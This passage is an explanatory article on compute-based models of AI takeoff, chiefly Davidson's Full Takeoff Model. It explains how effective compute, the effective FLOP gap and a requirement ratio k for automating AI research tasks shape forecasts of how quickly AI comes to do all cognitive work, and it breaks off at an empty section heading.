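# Separate task pools for AI research and the general economy in compute-based models of AI takeoff

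## How compute-based takeoff models work

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it. Compute-based takeoff models forecast the length of this period from the amount of computation used to train AI systems. Their forecasts depend on estimates of how much more computation it takes to train an AI that can do all of this work than one that can do some of it, and of how fast the largest training runs grow. The best-known of these models is the compute-centric framework in Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

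Forecasting advanced AI from computing power is much older than Davidson's model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who started from the number of operations per second in a human brain. Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report of 2020 instead used the computation needed to train such a system. Davidson kept Cotra's end point and added an earlier milestone and an economic model of what happens when AI starts doing AI research. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, coded the result as a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model (FTM). Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the parameters and rerun the simulation.

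### What takeoff time measures

Davidson defines takeoff time as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100%.

In Davidson's framework, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes much of a plumber's work, such as working out what is wrong and how to fix it. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so "20% of tasks" means tasks that drew 20% of the pay. AGI is AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether it is one system or a large collection of narrow ones. "Readily" means that the necessary changes to workflows would be profitable and would take an organisation at most a year. Automating a task, as opposed to merely being able to perform it, requires enough computing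 power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace the people now doing the work.

Davidson acknowledges that the 20% starting threshold is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as automated driving, and by 50% it could already be transforming the economy. The 20% threshold equals about $10 trillion a year, assuming world output of about $100 trillion, half of which goes to labour.

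Takeoff time is a measure of what AI could do. Regulation, caution or inertia might delay what it actually does for years. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that the speed of AI's impact probably matters more, but focuses on capabilities because forecasting them requires fewer extra assumptions.

### Effective compute

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A raw count of FLOP misses the improvement in algorithms, which lets later systems get more out of each one. Davidson therefore works with effective compute, which for the largest training run is a product of three things:

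effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software efficiency is relative to 2020. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms does the work of ten with 2020 algorithms, it counts as ten.

Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates:

g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

These are continuous growth rates, under which a quantity growing at rate g multiplies by e^g each year. Unlike ordinary year-on-year percentages, they can be added to get the growth rate of a product. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which software grows at 40%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and spending at 30%, for a total of 110%. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, converts this to roughly 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year, so a millionfold increase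 takes a little under 13 years.

The formula makes the strong assumption that every advance in algorithms has the same effect as multiplying the available compute. This implies that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had a few years to experiment with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected to Bio Anchors on this ground because he expected a paradigm change that no such multiplier could represent. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that no such change had come by early 2026, and that progress had stayed measurable in effective compute. This is decent evidence that effective compute is a good unit, but weaker evidence about the last stretch before AGI, which nobody had yet observed.

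### How far there is to go

Two quantities determine the distance. The first is the training requirement, the effective compute needed to train AGI. Cotra had estimated a similar threshold from biological analogies, such as the computation in a human brain, and gave a wide probability distribution. Davidson took the middle of that distribution, 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and raised it tenfold to 10³⁶ because Cotra's target was AI that transforms the economy, and full AGI seemed harder. The largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

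The other quantity is the effective FLOP gap: how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI for 100% of tasks than AI for 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 4 OOMs, which puts the 20% system at 10³² FLOP, but anything from about 1 to about 8 seemed plausible. The *Takeoff speeds report* weighs these considerations:

| Evidence | What it suggests for the gap | Weight given (1–5) |
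|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | Sets a ceiling | 5 |
| Limits of the AI systems of 2022 | Lowers the ceiling | 3 |
| Length of task AI must learn from | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Spread in difficulty between domains | About 5 OOMs, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement within one domain | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
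| Difficulty of automating part of a job | A smaller gap | 4 |

Davidson thought that even a training run of 10²⁷ effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest of 2022, would fall short of the 20% mark. If AGI takes 10³⁶ effective FLOP, the gap between the 20% mark and AGI is therefore less than 9 orders of magnitude.

Evidence from machine learning mostly points to a wide gap. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT language models on a set of benchmarks and found that the last benchmark to pass 90% would need 4 to 5 OOMs more training compute than the first. Davidson cut this to 3 OOMs to allow for more efficient training, then added 2 because paid work is more varied than benchmarks. Davidson also considered the progress between particular models. GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2, and his rough sense was that two more jumps of that size would take AI from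 a fifth of language tasks to all of them. Task length could widen the gap further. If AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from ten-second stretches of work but needs month-long stretches for the rest, that difference alone would account for about 5 OOMs. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he doubted how useful the concept was.

Comparisons between human brains suggest a smaller gap. Among humans, a brain 10% larger is associated with perhaps 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 such steps, or 110 points, which is the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. If a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the training compute, the whole human range spans only 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute. But AI does not improve evenly across tasks. Calculators have multiplied seven-digit numbers for decades, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do.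 An AI with such uneven abilities can do some paid tasks very early and others only very late, so the brain comparisons probably understate the gap.

Jobs are hard to split up in practice, which again narrows the gap between significant and full automation. An AI that can write a presentation from a perfectly formatted plan saves little work if a person has to produce the plan. Significant automation might therefore not happen until AI can do nearly the whole job, at which point full automation is close.

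The *Takeoff speeds report* presents its 4-OOM gap as a compromise between conflicting kinds of evidence. A modeller can't freely vary the gap while holding everything else fixed, because its likely size depends on how much compute AGI requires. If AGI takes only 10³⁰ FLOP, Davidson guesses a gap of 2 or 3 OOMs; if it takes 10³⁸ or more, he guesses 5 or 6.

### How fast investment alone closes the gap

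Davidson expected investors and governments to underrate AI at first and then stop fairly suddenly. The FTM represents this change as a single event called "wake-up". In the 2023 best guess, it happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Spending follows recent trends until wake-up, after which people expand chip production and research about as fast as they can.

Davidson used loose analogies to estimate how fast that would be. For chip production, he looked at the growth of munitions output in the Second World War (mostly 20% to 45% a year), the revenue of the chip manufacturer TSMC and the time it takes to build a chip factory, and settled on 22% a year. The share of the world's chips in the largest training run could also climb steeply for a few years before reaching a practical limit. Investment in hardware research would grow at 17% a year, up from 4% or 5%, and investment in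 software research at 25%, up from 20%.

The framework models how research spending improves chips and algorithms using a standard idea from growth economics. The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, or r = g(efficiency) / g(cumulative input), where g is the growth rate. Between 2006 and 2022, FLOP per dollar on graphics chips grew at 28% a year while cumulative hardware research grew at 5.4%, which gives an r of 5.2. The data for software were much poorer. Image-recognition research suggested an r of about 2.5, which Davidson, following Cotra, halved to 1.25, reasoning that progress towards AGI would be slower than progress on a well-defined benchmark.

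This set-up has diminishing returns. Doubling the cumulative total takes as much research as everyone has done so far, so a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. Growth in the cumulative total also lags behind growth in spending. If annual growth in hardware research spending suddenly rises from 5% to 17%, growth in the cumulative total takes about eight years to pass 10%.

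Put together, these guesses have effective compute in the largest run growing at about 0.7 OOM a year at first, and at about 0.4 once the largest run can take no greater share of the world's chips. Over the whole gap the average is about 0.5, and the simplest estimate of takeoff time follows:

4 OOMs ÷ 0.5 OOM per year = 8 years

The same gap takes 11 years or more with the growth rates in Bio Anchors, which start at 0.36 OOM a year. The time is not quite proportional to the gap. A gap of 2 OOMs takes just two or three years, because moving more chips into one training run early on covers about half of it.

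The growth rates in this calculation date from 2023. Alexander, citing John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's data, reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close. Most of the error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the roughly 1.3-fold they had forecast. Davidson had halved the software figure out of caution, which moved it further from the actual rate. Growth of 10.7-fold a year is slightly more than 1 OOM, so crossing a 4-OOM gap would take just under four years without any help from AI. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, its predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

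### What automation adds

The eight-year figure is for an odd scenario in which companies train increasingly capable AIs but use them only for demonstrations. To estimate the effects of using AIs for work, Davidson borrowed the task-based model that economists use for earlier kinds of automation. In this model, output depends on a large number of tasks, and people do all of them at first. When AI takes over some tasks, people move to the rest.

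If AI takes over half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice the labour. Total output then doubles, as long as AI keeps pace on its own tasks. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Output can rise further because AI copies can far outnumber the people they replaced. The size of this second gain depends on how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. For example, extra proofreading is little use to a publisher with too few manuscripts. On Davidson's best guess about such bottlenecks, even unlimited AI could multiply output by at most the cube of 1/(1 − x). Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating a fifth multiplies it by between 1.25 and about 2.

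According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation applies this reasoning to goods and services, hardware research and software research. At each time step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and uses that to determine the share of tasks AI can perform. It then checks that there is enough computing power to run the AIs (there nearly always is), calculates each sector's output, and updates software, chips and spending for the next step. Better software leads to more capable AI, which does more of the research and so improves software further. It also lets the same chips run more copies of the AI.

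A stripped-down version in the *Takeoff speeds report*, without the bottlenecks, gives a feel for when this starts to matter. If AI does a fraction f of software research tasks, total research input is

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is human labour and C is the effective compute running AI researchers. The growth rate of I is then (1 − f) × g(L) + f × g(C). With effective compute growing at 100% a year and human research effort at 25%, the AI term f × g(C) reaches 25% once f is a quarter. From there on AI adds more to research growth than rising human investment does. Bottlenecks would push the threshold up somewhat.

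The loop can speed up without new chips only if r is above 1. Imagine 1,000 AGIs that need a year to double the cumulative total of software research. If r is above 1, software efficiency more than doubles in that year, and the same chips can then run the equivalent of more than 2,000 AGIs. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but more than twice as many AGIs are doing it, so it takes less than a year. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson put r at 1.25, modestly above 1, and expected it to fall as the easier discoveries ran out. Hardware has a much higher r, but its loop is slower because factories have to make each new chip, whereas a better algorithm can run immediately on existing chips.

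In the FTM's best-guess scenario, modeling human investment more carefully raises the eight-year estimate to about 12 years, and automation then cuts it to about 5. (When Davidson varied the parameters at random, the median was about 3.) Automation therefore shortens takeoff by a factor of roughly 2.5, and most of the argument over models like this is about where that factor comes from.

Automating different tasks raises effective compute by different routes. Automated research raises software efficiency and FLOP per dollar directly. Automated accounting or retail raises effective compute only by making the economy richer, which increases spending on chips. In the stripped-down model, AI has to take over about 45% of general-economy tasks before this effect outweighs rising human investment in chips. A modeller would therefore put AI research tasks in a separate pool, with a requirement ratio,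 k, that expresses how much less effective compute it takes to automate them than general-economy tasks.

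## Assigning tasks and compute requirements to each pool

A modeller first decides which tasks go in each pool and how much weight each task gets, then estimates how much effective compute it takes to automate a given share of general-economy tasks. Dividing those estimates by k gives the compute requirements for AI research. Most of the judgement goes into the choices made before this division, which also determine what a given k means.

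### What goes in each pool

The FTM has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each is a formula for how much output a given amount of labour, equipment and computing power yields. But the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has only two levels of AI automation, one for goods and services and one for research, so hardware and software research share a requirement curve.

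The *Takeoff speeds report* weights general-economy tasks by 2020 pay. It also defines a task's weight more exactly, as the percentage by which doing 1% more of the task would raise world output. The two definitions agree if employers use labour efficiently, because pay then reflects what extra work is worth. The exact definition for AI research tasks is the same, but with research progress in place of world output. In both pools, a "task" is the smallest piece of a job, so that AI either can or can't do it.

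The same kind of work can have very different weights in the two pools. Suppose programming accounts for 2% of pay in the whole economy and 40% of pay in AI research (invented figures). An AI that can take over only programming then automates 2% of the first pool and 40% of the second. A modeller can therefore set k above 1 purely because of the mix of tasks, without assuming that any particular task is easier to automate in AI research.

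The weights stay at their 2020 values throughout the simulation, although the actual importance of tasks changes over time. Work that machines do cheaply tends to shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, while work that only people can do grows. New kinds of work also appear. Davidson suggests treating a new task as a new use for an existing task that AI can't yet do, which fits the way unautomated tasks gain importance in the FTM. This is a reasonable workaround, but he still worries that a fixed list of tasks could mislead. That risk is probably greater for AI research, where the daily work can change completely within a few years.

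### Work that AI cannot take over

The percentages in both pools refer to cognitive tasks only. Production also depends on machines and equipment, and neither people nor AI can stand in for these. In the simplified formulas of the *Takeoff speeds report*, which leave out bottlenecks between tasks, the three kinds of output are:

goods and services = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

hardware research = K^0.3 × L^(0.7(1−f)) × C^(0.7f)

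software research = L^(1−f) × C^f

K is equipment. As before, L is human labour, C is the effective compute running AI workers, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated. Each activity has its own K, L and C, and its f depends on its pool. The exponent on K is the share of all tasks that equipment does, which is 50% in goods and services, 30% in hardware research and zero in software research.

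When f reaches 1, human labour drops out of the formulas but equipment remains. Doubling the number of AI workers then multiplies software research by 2, hardware research by about 1.6 and the output of goods and services by only about 1.4. The same percentage of automation therefore has a larger effect in research than in the general economy, even when k is 1. This is also the main reason AI has to automate about 45% of general-economy tasks to outweigh rising human investment, against about 25% in research.

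The difference is larger in the full simulation, which includes bottlenecks. Davidson guesses that with unlimited AGIs and no additional equipment, world output would rise about 6-fold and the pace of hardware research about 100-fold. He calls the assumption behind these figures a wild guess.

The evidence for these shares is weak. Labour receives about 65% of income in rich countries and about 50% worldwide. Some of this is for physical work, but the *Takeoff speeds report* gives cognitive labour the full 50%. Davidson admits that this is too high for the world economy, but he cares more about the semiconductor industry, because in his model the general pool affects takeoff mainly by paying for chips. The 30% for hardware research comes from data on research of all kinds, where labour made up 65% of the cost, and possibly as much as 90%.

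The FTM also has no category for physical labour. It assigns each task either to equipment or to the human brain, and assumes AI can eventually do everything in the second group. Davidson thinks the manual part of a lab technician's job fits best with equipment.

The zero for software research holds only in the simplified formula. Researchers usually have to test an idea for a better algorithm by training models, which takes computing power. In the FTM, Davidson treats these experiments like equipment elsewhere in the model, as a fixed share of the work that neither people nor AI researchers can replace. The amount of experimentation depends on physical computation, not adjusted for better algorithms. In the model, an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers but gives them no more computing power for their experiments.

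| Production function | Output | Work outside the AI pools | Requirement curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | World output | 50%, done by equipment | General economy |
| Hardware research | FLOP per dollar | 30%, done by equipment | AI research |
| Software research | Software efficiency | A fixed share for computing experiments (none in the simplified formula) | AI research |

### Borderline cases

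Making chips belongs to the general economy, while designing them counts as research. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that the two often merge, for example when a new type of chip needs a new factory. The boundary matters because, in the FTM, AI workers enter research in large numbers but not chip factories, whose output speeds up only as much as the whole economy does. Davidson considers this assumption conservative, since demand for chips would probably draw AI into making them early on.

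Hardware research can also be defined more or less broadly. The FTM uses spending on semiconductor research, which was about $80 billion in 2022. Spending on all computing and electronics research was perhaps $400 billion, while research on AI chips alone would be a smaller category than either. Davidson thinks the narrow definition is better over a few years, when designers can adapt existing chips to AI, and the broad one is better over longer periods, when progress might need entirely new kinds of computer. The choice could easily affect k, because designing AI chips is mostly work on a computer, much like programming, whereas research on new materials involves a wider range of skills.

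The research pool excludes all science outside AI. A biologist's pay counts towards the weights of general-economy tasks, but discoveries in biology don't make the simulated economy more productive. Outside AI, technology improves at a preset rate. Davidson expects that including other research would make takeoff faster. The effect may be small, because doubling labour and equipment doubles output immediately, whereas doubling research only doubles the rate of discovery, and across the economy each doubling of cumulative research has raised productivity by much less than a doubling. It could be larger because people eventually want new products more than additional copies of old ones, and because research may face fewer legal and social barriers to automation than the sale of goods and services does. The omission matters more for forecasts of economic growth than for forecasts of what AI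 can do, because discoveries such as better drugs don't make AI more capable.

### Drawing the requirement curve

Davidson next estimates the training requirement for every share of general-economy tasks. He starts from the two amounts behind his 4-OOM gap, 10³² effective FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for 100%. He interpolates for the shares in between, as his shorter account, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, explains.

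The curve also has to extend below 20%, partly because wake-up happens at 6%. The *Takeoff speeds report* makes the distance from about 1% to 20% half as long as the gap from 20% to 100%, so a 4-OOM gap gives a distance of 2 OOMs. Each extra OOM of compute unlocks more tasks than the last. With the best-guess gap, the simulation's code places 5% of tasks at about 10^30.6 FLOP, 10% at 10^31.1 and 50% at 10^33.7. It connects these points with straight lines on a logarithmic compute scale.

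Davidson guesses that the distance from 1% to 20% is at least as long as the distance from 20% to 100%. He chose a shorter distance for the model so that users could try large gaps, because with the longer one some combinations of assumptions would contradict what had already happened. For example, if AGI took 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap was 4 OOMs, AI would have been able to do 1% of tasks at around 10²² FLOP, and the largest training runs were already hundreds of times bigger. One percent of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year, but estimates of AI revenue in 2022 ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion.

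Because the lower part of the curve always stretches in proportion to the gap, changing the requirement for the hardest tasks also changes the requirements for the easiest. If a modeller raises the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but leaves 20% of tasks at 10³², the gap grows from 4 to 7 OOMs, and the requirement for 5% of tasks falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. Making the final tasks harder therefore causes the simulated world to wake up to AI earlier. A modeller who doesn't believe this can set the lower thresholds by hand. The research pool is affected too, because its thresholds are scaled-down copies of the general ones.

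Davidson suspects that the length of the gap matters more than the exact shape of the curve, and he is probably right for a single pool. The lower part of the curve matters more when research has its own pool, because the automation of research might be well under way while the general economy is still below 20% automation.

The model also keeps the curve fixed over time, except for improvements in algorithms, which effective compute already covers. But automating one task can make related tasks easier to automate, because it standardises the surrounding work. For example, an office that already keeps machine-readable records needs a less capable AI for the next job. Davidson accepts this objection and thinks that a model that included this effect would produce fewer very fast or very slow takeoffs. In a very fast takeoff, the surrounding work would have no time to adapt, so the final tasks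 would need more capable AI. He left the effect out because estimates of training requirements are already so uncertain that including it would make little noticeable difference.

A modeller can also use real automation to position the curve, but has to keep track of which pool the evidence comes from. According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision of Davidson's model, AI systems could probably already automate roughly 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, and accounting for this lowers the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³² effective FLOP. This evidence fixes a point on the research curve. To estimate the AGI requirement, the modeller has to follow that curve up to all research tasks and then multiply by k, because AGI must also do general-economy tasks. With the FTM's curve and a 4-OOM gap, the requirement for all research tasks is about 5.4 OOMs above the requirement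 for 5% of them. If k is 10, the requirement for all general-economy tasks is another OOM higher, so leaving out the multiplication by k would underestimate the AGI requirement by a factor of ten.

### Dividing by k

The requirement ratio compares the same percentage in each pool:

k = requirement for x% of general-economy tasks ÷ requirement for x% of AI research tasks

In the simplest version, k is the same for every x, so the research curve has the same shape as the general one but sits log₁₀(k) OOMs lower. If k is 10 and the general thresholds for 20% and 100% of tasks are 10³² and 10³⁶ FLOP, the research thresholds are 10³¹ and 10³⁵ FLOP, still 4 OOMs apart. Making research easier in this way starts its automation sooner but doesn't reduce the number of OOMs of compute between start and finish.

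k has to divide every threshold for this to work. If a modeller divides only the top one, the research curve runs from 10³² to 10³⁵ FLOP. Research then has no lead when the general economy reaches 20%, and its own gap shrinks to 3 OOMs. This assumes instead that only the harder research tasks are easier to automate than their counterparts elsewhere. Which thresholds k divides in the code is worth checking before modifying the simulation.

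A worked example shows how large a lead k produces. It simplifies the FTM's curve to one straight line, on which each OOM above the 20% threshold adds the same number of percentage points. Let T be the effective compute that automates 20% of general-economy tasks, G the gap in OOMs and E the effective compute in the largest training run. Then

share of general-economy tasks = 0.2 + 0.8 × log₁₀(E/T) ÷ G

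AI research reaches each share with k times less compute, so a run of size E does for research what a run of size kE does for the general economy:

share of AI research tasks = 0.2 + 0.8 × log₁₀(kE/T) ÷ G

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

research lead = 0.8 × log₁₀(k) ÷ G

With a gap of 4 OOMs and a k of 10, the difference is 0.8 × 1 ÷ 4, or 20 percentage points, so when AI can do 20% of general-economy tasks, it can do 40% of AI research tasks. The table shows the result for other values, keeping 20% of general-economy tasks at 10³² FLOP.

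| k | Compute for 20% of research tasks | Research share at 20% of the general economy, gap of 4 OOMs | Same, gap of 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³² | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 3 × 10³¹ | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 10³¹ | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 60% | 100% |

The lead depends on how k compares with the gap. A k of 10 covers a quarter of a 4-OOM gap but half of a 2-OOM gap, so the lead doubles from 20 percentage points to 40. With a k of 100 and a gap of 2 OOMs, AI can do all research tasks when it reaches 20% of the general economy. Two forecasters who both say that research is ten times easier to automate might therefore expect very different futures, so it helps to ask each for the gap as well.

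The FTM's own curve gives slightly smaller leads because it rises more slowly just above 20%. With a gap of 4 OOMs, research is at about 37% instead of 40% when k is 10, and about 56% instead of 60% when k is 100. These differences are trivial compared with the uncertainty about the gap.

The straight line is badly wrong below 20%, however. With a k of 10, AI can do 20% of research tasks at 10³¹ FLOP. At that point, the extended line puts the general economy at zero, while the FTM's curve puts it at about 9%, which is past wake-up. The full curve is therefore better for studying the early part of research automation.

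The arithmetic also helps interpret verbal descriptions. Davidson writes that the FTM has "slightly lower" training requirements for research, giving the example of AI that can do 20% of economic tasks but may already have automated 40% of research tasks. This example implies a k of 10 on the straight line and about 14 on the FTM's curve. A tenfold difference is slight only compared with a 10,000-fold gap. Whether research tasks are that much easier depends on the tasks themselves and can't be determined from the formula.

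### Where a single ratio goes wrong

A constant k implies that research tasks need less compute than general tasks by the same factor, from the easiest tasks to the hardest. There is no particular reason to expect this. Routine programming might need 30 times less compute than the easier office work, while choosing a research direction might be as hard as the hardest general tasks. In the straight-line example, the compute requirement for 20% of research tasks would then be about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the requirement for 100% would stay at 10³⁶ FLOP.

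| General-economy tasks | AI research tasks, k = 10 throughout | AI research tasks, k falling from 30 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 42% |
| 60% | 80% | 71% |
| 80% | 100% | 85% |

The two versions are almost the same when AI can do 20% of the general economy. By 80%, AI does all research in one version, while people still do 15% of it in the other. Evidence about early research automation can't distinguish between them, so a modeller who estimates k from the first tasks AI automates is assuming how automation of the last ones will go.

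In an extreme case, nearly all research tasks are easy and a long tail of a few tasks is very hard. Davidson listed this possibility among the appendices still to add to the *Takeoff speeds report*. Suppose k is 10 for most research tasks but 1 for the hardest 5%. Research then reaches 95% when the general economy is just short of 80%, and stays there until compute has grown by about another OOM. This greatly delays the date when AI can do 100% of research tasks. But automating 95% of tasks already multiplies research output by at least 20, ignoring equipment and experiments, so most of the acceleration would not be delayed. Forecasters who care about the acceleration should probably look at 90% or 95% as well as 100%.

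Software and hardware research also share one k, which may fit neither well. If k were 10 for software and 1 for hardware, AI that could do 20% of general-economy tasks could do 40% of software research tasks and 20% of hardware research tasks. A shared k of about 3 would put both at 30%, which is too low for software and too high for hardware. These errors don't cancel, because better chips take longer to improve AI than better software does. Giving each kind of research its own k would be easy, but it would require a second estimate that is just as hard to justify.

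The FTM already accounts for hardware research's dependence on laboratories and test equipment by assuming that AI can never take over 30% of the work. The ratio k for hardware research should therefore reflect only how hard the remaining cognitive work is. Setting k low because of laboratories and equipment would count the same obstacle twice.

### From performing tasks to automating them

The curves so far show which tasks AI can perform. Automating them also depends on the runtime requirement, the computing power needed to run an AI that does one human's worth of work. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, this is 10¹⁷ effective FLOP per second for the hardest tasks and 10¹⁵ for the 20% mark. This spread of two orders of magnitude is half the spread in training requirements. A model that takes ten times as much compute to run typically takes about a hundred times as much to train, and having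 to learn from longer stretches of work increases the compute needed for training but not for running the model.

Davidson then adjusts these figures for the advantages that an AI worker has over a person, which he estimates separately for each pool. In both pools, he includes a factor of 3 for not needing sleep or leisure and a factor of 2 for better motivation. For research, he adds a factor of 10 for thinking faster. AI might be able to think 1,000 times as fast as a person, and one researcher with 1,000 years would probably achieve more than 1,000 researchers with a year each, since the larger group would duplicate some of each other's work. He doubts that speed matters as much in producing goods. The factors multiply to 60 for research and 6 for goods and services. Dividing 10¹⁷ by each gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a human researcher's work and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ for a general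 worker's.

These estimates therefore imply a second ratio, for runtime compute, of 10. This ratio is independent of k, so AI could need the same training for both pools and still take a tenth as much compute to run as a researcher as it would in the general economy.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, neither pool is short of computing power. A four-month training run of 10³⁶ FLOP uses about 10²⁹ FLOP per second, and afterwards the same chips could do the work of trillions of people. The distinction between performing and automating starts to matter if AGI is easy to train. If training takes 10³⁰ FLOP, again over four months, the chips provide about 10²³ FLOP per second, enough for the work of nearly 60 million researchers or nearly 6 million workers in the wider economy.

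Sixty million is far more people than work in AI research. The FTM starts with 1.6 million in software research and 16 million in hardware research in 2022, and the *Takeoff speeds report* describes both figures as 10 to 100 times too high. Six million is a tiny fraction of the billions of people in the wider economy, and using ten times as many chips would not change that. AI could then automate all of AI research while being able to perform, but not automate, all the tasks in the general economy. This happens even if k is 1, so a modeller would be wrong to attribute the earlier automation of research to a difference in training requirements.

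Spare computing power can also make up for less training. Davidson cites an OpenAI finding that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. If this works for other tasks, an AI trained with a hundredth of the compute that AGI requires might do all of an AGI's work, given much more time to think. Davidson guesses that such methods could cut the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude.

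The benefit is greatest where there are few people to replace. In his example, a 10³⁴-FLOP system with enough computing power to run 100 billion full AGIs might do as much work as 1 billion of them. That would be far more than enough to replace the tens of thousands of people who worked on software research for the most advanced AI, but too little to replace every worker in the world. Including this trade-off therefore widens research's lead beyond what k alone gives, and a modeller who includes it shouldn't also raise k to account for research's spare computing power.

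## Choosing how much easier research tasks are

Nobody can measure k directly, so a modeller has to estimate it from arguments about the work and data on what AI already does. Both are easy to misuse. Many of the arguments are about how soon people will adopt AI, but k covers only the compute needed to train an AI that can do the work. The figures that companies publish, such as success rates, aren't shares of tasks.

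### What Davidson's model assumes

Davidson describes k in two ways that seem to conflict. In one passage of his summary, he gives the FTM "slightly lower" requirements for research, as though this were part of the standard settings. In another, he says takeoff is shorter when he varies the parameters at random than in his best guess, partly because the random runs allow for "the possibility that it's easier" to automate research. That sounds as if k is 1 in his best guess.

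The summary doesn't give the values of k needed to settle this. Davidson put his conservative, best-guess and aggressive values, and his reasons for them, in a parameter table on the simulation's website. Anyone running the model would do better to use that table than to guess the values from their labels.

His published results do show whether the best guess is above 1, however. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives takeoff times for both pools in the scenario where AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP:

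| | General-economy tasks | AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With AI speeding up research and the economy | 5.0 years | 5.5 years |
| Without that effect | 14.0 years | 12.5 years |

This scenario has plenty of computing power for running the AIs, so if k were 1, AI would reach each percentage in both pools at the same moment and the two columns would be identical. The direction of the differences also shows which pool starts first. When AI speeds up its own development, compute grows faster and faster, so the later pool finishes its takeoff in less time. Without that effect, growth slows once the largest run can't take a greater share of the world's chips, so the later pool takes longer. In both rows the later pool is the general economy, so k is above 1 in the best guess. The size of k is harder to work out, because the differences also depend on how fast compute is growing at each end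 of the gap.

The random runs include much larger values. According to a footnote in the summary, some of the weight in these runs is on research being "significantly easier", so that AI has already automated most research tasks by the time it reaches 20% of the general economy. On the FTM's curve, automating half of research tasks by then requires a k of about 50 if the effective FLOP gap is 4 OOMs, but only about 7 if the gap is 2 OOMs. The two passages are compatible because the best guess can give research a modest advantage while some of the random runs give it a large one.

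### Why research might need less compute

Programmers can often check code by running it. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's comments on Davidson's work, points out that this can supply unlimited training data. An AI writes a program, a computer runs the tests, and the AI learns from the result without anyone marking it. Most paid work has no such check. A company may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether a letter to an angry customer was a good one. The reviewer adds that AI research has many benchmarks, which compare models by a numerical score that an automated search can try to raise.

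Mistakes also matter less in research. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to an article from Epoch AI, argues that science depends on its best ideas and can ignore the bad ones. If so, an AI that occasionally has brilliant ideas could be useful in research long before it is dependable enough for surgery. The strength of this argument depends on how much it costs to test ideas. Suppose one in twenty of an AI's ideas works, compared with one in five of an expert's. If each test costs $10, finding a working idea costs $200 with the AI and $50 with the expert, a trivial difference next to the expert's salary. If each test is a training run costing $1 million, finding one costs $20 million with the AI and $5 million with the expert, so the laboratory would rather pay the expert. The argument is therefore good for small experiments but weak for ideas that have to be tested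 at full scale.

The reply also argues that intelligence matters more in research than in most jobs, so a researcher who is two standard deviations cleverer than a colleague might be vastly more productive. I don't think this clearly favours a high k.

It makes a very intelligent AI valuable in research, but it also means that an AI as good as a mediocre researcher has taken over little of the work that drives progress.

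AI companies also know their own work unusually well and hold private records of it, such as the full history of their code. They can devote more of a training run to research tasks than to, say, insurance claims, so a run of a given size produces a model that can do a higher share of research tasks. This part of k depends on the companies' choices, so k falls if they shift their training towards office work because it sells better, even though the tasks haven't changed.

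### Why research might need as much compute, or more

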